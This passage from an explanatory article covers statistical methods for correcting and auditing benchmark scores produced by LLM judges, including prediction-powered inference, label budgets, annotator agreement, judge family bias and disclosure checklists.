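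The judge is useful because its errors vary less than the marks do. The 100 human labels alone give an interval of ±9.7 points, while the combined estimate gives ±8.2. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight given to the judge. In this example, the best weight is 0.67, which gives 58 + 0.67 × (73 − 71) = 59.3% with an interval of ±7.6 points. The 100 labels then provide about as much information as 160 labels without a judge. The best weight for a useless judge is zero, so a well-chosen weight can't make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

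Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the batch it corrects, while the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse old labels as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Suppose the candidate improves and gets 80% of a new batch of questions right, while the judge's error rates don't change. The judge accepts 0.95 × 80 + 0.40 × 20 = 84% of the new answers. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old difference of 13 points and gives 71%, which is too low because the candidate now gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct figure, (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 80%.

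Prediction-powered inference also works with graded marks, such as the 1-to-5 scale in Naser and colleagues' engineering benchmark. If the differences between human marks and the jury's marks had a standard deviation of one point, engineers would have to mark about 270 answers each from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to detect a lead of 0.17 points with a 95% interval. They would need only a handful of answers to detect GPT-5's lead of 1.52 points over Llama 3.1 8B. The engineers would have to mark the answers without using GPT-5 Mini's key, because otherwise the key's errors would enter the human marks too, and the correction would leave them in the scores.

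### Why each candidate needs its own labels

Labelling only one candidate's answers and applying the judge's error rates on them to every other candidate would save a lot of work, but it is safe only if the judge has the same error rates for all candidates. A faulty answer key makes those rates differ, as the earlier example with four candidates showed. In the following table, people labelled only candidate A's answers and found that the judge accepts 100% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones.

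| Candidate | True score | Judged score | Corrected with A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 82% | 70% |
| C (key writer's family) | 75% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| B | 90% | 86% | 76.7% |
| D | 95% | 83% | 71.7% |

Only A's score is right. The formula can't change the ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and then divides by the same number. It has only widened the wrong gaps, so C now leads B by 14 points instead of 8.4. If the rates were measured on B's own answers, the formula would give B its true 90%.

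*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose official answers can stand in for human labels. By those official answers, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen on the biology questions.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
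|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction put Qwen far ahead, and its 95% intervals excluded a tie. Both judges were much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Qwen than for Gemma. For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33 points in the table.

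Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but s − f was so close to zero for Gemma that the intervals were more than 90 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the size. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so the two similar overestimates may both come from an unrepresentative sample of labelled answers.

A shared correction can mislead even when the judges pass a check for equal error rates. On mathematics questions, the two candidates were almost tied, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how accurately the judges scored them. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels put the gap at less than one point.

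Some methods allow a judge's error rates to vary within one candidate's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its statistical model, and one version lets these rates differ between groups of answers. This suits a judge that is reliable on short calculations but poor on essays, though researchers still need to know how reliable it is in each group.

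Fiedler recommends that a published score state whether it is corrected, which method was used, whose answers people labelled and which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. A comparison of two candidates should also give s and f for each, and an interval for the difference in s − f. If these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

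### Labelling answers that the whole jury agrees on

The sample that people label should include answers on which the jury was unanimous, because unanimous juries are sometimes wrong. Suppose a jury marks 1,000 answers and is unanimous on 700 of them, including 70 wrong answers that every judge accepts. On the other 300, the majority accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones. In total, the jury accepts 120 wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones, so the score is 8 percentage points too high.

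If people check only the 300 disputed answers, they find 50 wrong acceptances and 40 wrong rejections, which nearly cancel out. Correcting those answers lowers the score by one point and leaves 7 points of inflation. Treating the disputed answers as typical of all 1,000 would lower it by 3.3 points, still too little. Labelling more disputed answers doesn't help, because the remaining errors are among the undisputed ones.

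People can still label disputed answers more often, as long as the unanimous ones also have a known chance of selection. For example, they could label 100 of the 300 disputed answers and 100 of the 700 unanimous ones. Each labeled disputed answer would count three times in the correction, and each labeled unanimous one seven times. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

Researchers sometimes decide what to label next based on the results so far, for instance by collecting more votes on two models that seem close. Many versions of prediction-powered inference don't account for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes influence which pair of models people compare next.

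### How many labels a judge can save

People could separate two strong candidates without any judge. Suppose both are right on about 85% of questions and differ by 4 points. If people mark n answers from each, and the two samples are independent, a 95% interval of ±4 points for the difference requires

n = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 610

About 610 human labels per candidate give a ±4-point interval on the difference between two candidates' scores. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take four times as many, or about 2,450 per candidate. With 610 labels each, a true lead of 4 points would be statistically clear only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1,250 labels per candidate. Using the same questions for both candidates reduces these numbers. If exactly one of the two candidates is right on 14% of the questions, about 330 questions would be enough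 for the ±4-point interval.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much a judge can reduce this work. If r is the correlation between human and judge marks on a candidate's answers, no unbiased method can make a random sample of labels worth more than

1 / (1 − r²)

times as many labels, however many answers the judge marks. They also proved that r² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the true marks at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. A judge that is no more accurate than the candidate can therefore at best halve the number of labels. In the example, that means at least 305 per candidate instead of 610.

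The reason is that a strong candidate gives few wrong answers. Suppose a candidate answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 85 of those 100 answers correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy rejects all 15 wrong answers but also 15 right ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, and people have to label answers to learn that share. For this judge, r² is 0.41, so each human label used with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.7 labels used alone, and people would still need to label about 360 answers per candidate. When the judge is as accurate as the candidate, this factor approaches two only as their accuracy approaches 100%.

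A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a candidate is right on 90% of questions, and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random. The judge will agree with people on 82% of the answers, and its average score will be correct. But researchers don't know in advance that the judge's bias is zero, and finding that out takes as many labels as measuring the candidate's accuracy directly.

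In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor stayed below two for every candidate. Savings increased when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no, but the factor stayed below two for the strongest candidates.

Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from two to eight, and 610 labels could in principle become 76. This might apply to a judge that can run a program or look up an official answer. It is less likely to apply when one model has to decide whether another model's engineering argument is sound. The limit also applies only to methods that measure the judge's bias separately for each candidate.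 Sharing error rates between candidates could save more labels, but Fiedler's biology results show that this can fail badly.

### When a judge may replace people

The corrections treat human marks as the truth, but people disagree on many tasks. Researchers may also only want to know whether a judge does as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for this. It requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

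The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator agree with the others on each item. Suppose the judge does better than annotator 1 on 12 of 100 items, annotator 1 does better on 20, and they tie on 68, so annotator 1 leads by 8 percentage points. The test gives the judge an allowance because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the judge would replace experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The judge beats an annotator if the annotator's lead is significantly smaller than the allowance. The 8-point lead here is significantly below 20 (p ≈ 0.02, before correcting for several tests). The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, so with three annotators it must beat two.

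Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 and ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, where people rate summaries. With four worked examples in the prompt, two of the models passed on SummEval. Almost all the models passed on identifying customers' opinions in restaurant reviews. Newer models may do better, but the differences between tasks suggest that a judge should pass the test on the task it will be used for.

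Most benchmarks don't have the same people mark every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to this. It repeatedly draws a few human marks for each item, replaces one with the judge's mark, and checks whether the marks in the mixed group agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough.

Both tests measure agreement with people, not correctness. For yes-or-no marks, Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. A judge can pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes or fail by correctly disagreeing with them. Passing doesn't mean that a candidate's score is accurate. With the 20-point allowance, a judge can be clearly worse than an expert and still pass. A judge can also pass despite favouring its own model family if the test items include few answers from that family.

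### Errors in the human labels

Even random mistakes by human labelers distort a corrected score. If people mark 10% of answers wrongly at random, candidates with true scores of 60% and 90% receive 58% and 82%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. More labels of the same quality would only narrow the interval around the wrong numbers. If three people mark each answer and err independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time and the gap recovers to 28 points, but a majority vote can't correct a mistake that all three make.

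Experts may agree less than their raw agreement suggests. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists checked points made in human and AI reviews of research papers. Two experts agreed on whether a point was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 80% of cases. This can happen when experts consider most points correct, and kappa then gives little information about whether they would find the same errors.

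Reliable ratings are even harder to get in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of chatbot answers. Only about 27% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected differences between the answers. Under the standard formula for averaging raters, that share would rise to about 52% for the mean of three such experts and about 79% for the mean of ten. But the experts disagreed partly because they followed different clinical approaches, and they disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Averaging more experts would make the score more stable but wouldn't settle which approach is right.

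How many people should mark each answer depends on what the benchmark measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. The researchers simulated ratings for two models, one deliberately worse, using patterns from five real datasets on toxic language, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. Google presented the results in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, March 2026).

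According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can often be enough, but even a much larger number can give unreliable results if it is split poorly between items and raters per item. If a benchmark uses only the majority's verdict, many items with a few raters each work better. Measuring the range of opinion takes fewer items with more raters each, because the majority label is the same whether six out of ten people find a comment offensive or all ten do.

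This distinction may explain why studies seem to give opposite advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when one person rated each item than when two people rated half as many items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible on the same budget. The first study had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test numbers that high. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers need larger budgets when they account for each rater's consistent habits, such as strictness.

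The advice to use more than ten raters applies to questions of opinion. An engineering calculation has a right answer, and ten people who read it quickly may all miss the same error. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that a larger group of raters isn't guaranteed to be more reliable than a smaller one when there is an objective truth, and recommends establishing that truth for at least a sample of items. For the beam question, one engineer who works out the bending moment before seeing the key or the candidate's answer would give a better label than ten people who compare the two.

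## Which judges and checks are independent

An engineer who works out the bending moment before seeing the key can catch a mistake by GPT-5 Mini because she is unlikely to make the same one. Choosing a judge from a different developer gives less assurance that its mistakes will differ. An extra judge improves a jury only if it is right on questions where the key and the other judges are wrong.

Researchers can measure how independent two judges are by the share of the first judge's mistakes that the second gets right. If their errors were independent, that share would equal the second judge's overall accuracy. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the share was about 41%, while overall accuracy was about 68%.

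*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Correlation is a better guide to independence than the number of developers, but accurate judges can give correlated verdicts even when their errors are independent. Suppose half of the answers are right and two judges err independently. If both judges are 95% accurate, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.81 because both are usually right. If both are 60% accurate, the correlation is only 0.04. A rule based only on correlation would discount the more accurate pair and keep the less accurate one. To find out whether the errors are correlated, researchers need correct marks for at least a sample of the answers.

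### A different kind of judge with the same mistakes

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work differently also make different errors. A *decision model* reads an answer and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text, whereas ordinary model judges reason before they answer. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge marked the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, drawn from seven benchmarks with human judgments.

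The decision models did well for their price. Of 27 comparisons with the language models, Jev was significantly less accurate in four and the Decider in five, and the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. But all the judges made similar mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven question sets with graded scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) on these 84 errors.

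Some of this overlap would occur anyway, for example because all the judges tend to mark low. To allow for that, the researchers counted how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other answers with the same criterion and human grade. From this, they expected 50% of the verdicts to match. For the Decider, 86.5% matched, compared with an expected 48%. The figure for Jev stayed at about 95% or higher when the researchers asked the language models to reason longer or replaced them with more expensive models from the same companies.

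Many of these errors are debatable. Seventy-two of Jev's 84 errors came from sets where several people had rated each answer, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those 72. The judges also worked from rewritten criteria, while the raters had each benchmark's original instructions, so all the judges may have missed the same unwritten convention. Either way, the models can't correct one another, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to reproduce human marks.

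Combining the judges therefore added little. A jury that took the median grade did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge in any of the study's conditions. The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model marks everything and passes its uncertain cases to a language model. The cascade's main benefit was lower cost. With the three main language models, it gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight.

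The exception was a set of essays by language learners. The Decider matched the human grade 47% of the time, Gemini 30%, and the other two language models about 15%. Gemini was right on only 9% of the grades that the Decider got wrong, while the published figures imply that the Decider was right on about 32% of those that Gemini got wrong. Using the Decider to check Gemini could therefore correct far more errors than the reverse. These figures depend on how the human averages were rounded, since nearly half fell midway between two grades.

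### What each kind of check can catch

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Code that fails, even if every model expects it to work | Faults outside the tests, or a misread task if a model wrote the tests |
| Formal proof checking | Invalid steps in a proof | A formal statement that differs from the original question |
| Expert key, with a model matching answers to it | Convincing wrong answers | Errors in the key, and right answers missing from it |
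| Judge with extra information | Mistakes on questions that the judge couldn't answer alone | Errors in that information, and some self-preference |
| Judge from another family | Part of the favour towards relatives | Errors and tastes that most models share |
| People who work without seeing the key | Errors that all the models share | Common human mistakes, and questions beyond their expertise |

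Running a program is the most independent check where it is possible, because the result doesn't depend on what any model expects. But if a model wrote the tests and misread the task, an output with the same misreading will pass.

Formal proof checking has a similar limit. The candidate writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies each step, but a person or model first has to translate the question into that language. If a model translates it and accidentally assumes that x is both positive and negative, any conclusion follows, and the program will accept a proof of it.

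Code can also take over parts of a judge's work. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined judges that check whether a model followed instructions. On tasks such as counting words, the verdict could look stable even when the reasoning behind it changed. That reasoning was sometimes stable only about 19% of the time, because the numbers in it kept changing. The study recommends using code for anything code can verify and keeping model judges for questions of meaning.

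Most questions need a judge that understands the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask the judge only whether a candidate's answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested this on mathematics problems that a program can also mark, and measured the judge's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3 1.7B, which is about 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

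On science and professional questions, where no program could mark the answers, the best models for matching answers to a reference agreed with people about as closely as two people agreed with each other. But the people and the models used the same reference, so a mistake in it would mostly have led both to the same wrong mark, which would have counted as agreement.

Rankings changed when 17 models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Several of OpenAI's models rose, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. One possible reason is that the options contain clues. A small model trained on the options alone, without the questions, picked the right answer 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, against 10% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had written many of the wrong options. The two formats also test different skills, so the change doesn't prove that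 the old ranking was wrong. The new ranking is still the better guide for a buyer who wants a model to write answers.

The new ranking hardly depended on which of three models did the matching, but Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether candidates could fool the matching model with vague answers or several answers at once. The method also needs questions with a single right answer. Removing all other questions cut the question sets by more than half and left a larger share of science and engineering questions.

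Judges can receive other information that the candidates lack, such as worked solutions, marking guidelines or descriptions of an image. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) found that marking guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.1% to 94.4%. The weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same accuracy as Pro without guidelines. These results may somewhat overstate the gains, because a model wrote some of the guidelines from human-rated answers in the same benchmark.

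The extra information was less effective against self-preference. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged answers to a set of questions about images, the share of its errors consistent with favoring its own answers was 43.3% without the information and 45.5% with it. These percentages would match 13 of 30 errors and 5 of 11. If those are the actual counts, the number of such errors fell from 13 to 5, but the sample is too small to show whether their share changed.

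### Auditing a ranking step by step

An auditor should first list which model wrote the key and which judges and candidates are related to it, including any that learned from its output. These links aren't always clear from the developers' names. Perplexity's Decider is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, but its training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label examples, so it has a link to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared it with. The University of New Hampshire article gives RankZephyr and RankVicuna, two models that sort search results, as examples of systems that already have a signal like a model judge's built in. Shared lineage doesn't by itself discredit a ranking, but it means the models can't be called independent. In the engineering benchmark of Naser and colleagues, OpenAI made the model that wrote the key, one of the judges and the winning model.

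To check the answer key, someone else should write new keys for a random sample of questions without seeing the old ones, and the same judges should then score the same answers again. In the earlier example with four candidates, C led B by 8.4 points only because its answers contained the same mistakes as the key. With correct keys for 100 questions, B would lead C by 15 points, with a 95% interval of ±7. A reversal like this discredits the ranking. A clear drop in the scores of all the models related to the key writer would discredit it almost as much.

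If another model writes the second answer key, disagreement between the keys is more informative than agreement, because both may be wrong where they agree. If each question has one right answer and the keys differ on 10% of questions, at least one key is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 5%.

One way to check a jury's ranking is to remove each family of judges in turn. In the test by Awuni and colleagues, panels with different mixes of judges gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. The average family preference they found, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard. If one judge in a jury of five had that preference, it would raise the average score of a candidate from its family by about 1.3 points, which is more than the median gap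 of 1.1. If removing the judges from its family costs a candidate its place, and the drop exceeds sampling error, the place is not good evidence of quality. Even if the order holds, the remaining judges may share a mistake.

An auditor should exclude judges from scoring their relatives, but first has to correct for how strict each judge is, using the four candidates unrelated to any of the judges. Without that correction, the exclusion can reverse a ranking even if no judge favoured anyone. In the engineering benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.41 points below the average and Mistral Small 3 marked 0.29 above it, which puts GPT-4.1 Mini about 0.12 above. Excluding relatives would leave GPT-5 with one strict and one lenient judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 with two lenient ones. GPT-5's score would fall from 4.48 to about 4.4, while Claude Sonnet 4's would rise from 4.31 to about 4.5. If the order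 still changes after the correction, the original order depended on how the judges treated their relatives.

**Planted wrong answers.** The auditor adds answers that someone has verified to be wrong and counts how many the jury accepts. If none of 60 pass, the false acceptance rate is probably below 5%. Real mistakes by several candidates are better for this than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. AICET found that a high Elo rating didn't predict how well a model caught invalid outputs, so a strong model may not be good at this. The ranking is in doubt if the jury accepts many more of one candidate's wrong answers than of another's.

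**Planting wrong keys** tests whether the checks on the key work. Naser and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate a tenth of their question-answer pairs. If such a checker flagged only 30 of 100 planted wrong keys and 2% of the dataset's own keys, with no false alarms, about 6.7% of the dataset's own keys would be wrong. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is guaranteed only up to an error rate of about 2%, so their order would be in doubt. The auditor should also give the judges planted keys along with answers that repeat the same mistakes. If nearly all of those answers pass, the jury offers little protection against a bad key.

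Outsiders should mark a random sample of the answers, including some on which the jury was unanimous, without seeing the key, the jury's verdicts or the candidates' names. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowd workers labelled texts with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made the workers more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. The same model later scored higher against the labels it had influenced.

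The outsiders also have to agree on what they are judging. In the article's example, a chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer might accept the answer as accurate, while another might reject it because the user could miss the deadline. If the outsiders rank two candidates in the opposite order from the jury, by more than the margin of error, the ranking of those two is wrong or depends on a different standard of quality.

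### Who should audit, and with what access

Benchmark designers can run these tests themselves, but someone with no model in the ranking should choose the samples and the planted errors. Otherwise, the designer can unintentionally pick cases that the jury handles well.

Google published a method for auditing model judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, teams using it should have a judge mark the same output several times to see whether its scores are stable, compare its verdicts with those of human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges instead of one.

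The advice to correct for chance has strong support. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than simple agreement, so a judge that agreed with people 75% of the time would have a kappa of about 0.34 to 0.42. Stability is a weaker test because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

For the third part, Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the mark for accuracy. It also recommends having at least two models mark the same output, and says that comparing their verdicts can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. But this comparison can't detect mistakes that the models share, like those Rao and Callison-Burch found. The three parts that Lagonsin describes test only the judges, so a team could follow all of them and still use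 a faulty answer key.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, recommends testing a judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is enough to find an unusable judge, but not to estimate a judge's error rates closely. If 20 of 40 examples are bad and the judge accepts four of those 20, its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

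With the raw verdicts, not just the averages, an outside auditor can remove judges or exclude related models. Testing the answer key requires the questions, keys and answers, and rerunning the jury also requires the exact prompts. The Collective Intelligence Project's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which changing only the comparison prompt substantially reordered a model's ranking of haikus.

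Version numbers also matter because a score can change when only the judge has changed, as Yang and colleagues point out. Even careful researchers can find these numbers hard to get. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the model names they used didn't specify a fixed version, so the same requests may later return different verdicts.

Some benchmarks keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a pilot for evaluations in which the developer's model answers the evaluator's questions inside a protected computing environment, so the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't receive the model's weights. This can keep a test secret, but someone still has to check that its answer key is right.

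### Cost, and questions that no expert can settle

The easiest steps use verdicts that already exist, so removing judge families takes only some computing time. Planted errors require a few hundred more calls to the judges. Human work takes the most time. The financial analysts who wrote questions for Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to write and check each one. At that rate, 100 new engineering keys would take 100 hours, and all 57,750 would take about 30 years of full-time work. Marking is faster when a reliable key exists. Graders in Chandak and colleagues' study spent a little over a minute on each answer, so 200 answers would take more than three hours.

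An audit can start with the models whose ranking matters to the reader. If a company is choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, new answer keys and human marks for those two models' answers are more useful than another judge for all seven models.

On some tasks, even experts can't reliably say which answer is better. Designers can sometimes avoid this by starting from the solution. For example, an engineer could put a known fault into a working design for a water treatment plant and ask candidates to find it. The judge can then check their answers against the known fault, without anyone having to solve the problem first. If almost every candidate fails, the designer can give them hints taken from the solution, as Zhou and colleagues did with difficult science and mathematics problems. Predictions can be scored once the outcome is known.

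These methods don't cover every task. When therapists from different schools disagree about a chatbot's reply, there may be no hidden solution or later event that settles the question. A jury can then only rank replies by its members' preferences, and a report should describe the result as a preference ranking.

### What a report should disclose

Researchers often leave out basic information even about human marking. In an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation that the Hindustan Times article cites, more than half didn't report whether the human reviewers agreed with one another, and less than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. To make a ranking from a model jury usable, a report should give:

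- the author of the key, including the version and prompt if it was a model, and the share of keys that a person or program verified
- the version, prompt and date of use for every judge
- all known links between the key writer, judges and candidates, including shared training data
- the raw verdicts, including unusable ones, and the rule for combining them
- each judge's sensitivity and false acceptance rate for each candidate, with the number of human labels behind those figures
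- what the human markers saw, how often they agreed, and how they settled disputes
- the ranking with a second key, without each judge family, and with judges excluded from scoring their relatives
- the pairs of candidates whose order held in all these tests, with the remaining pairs listed as undecided
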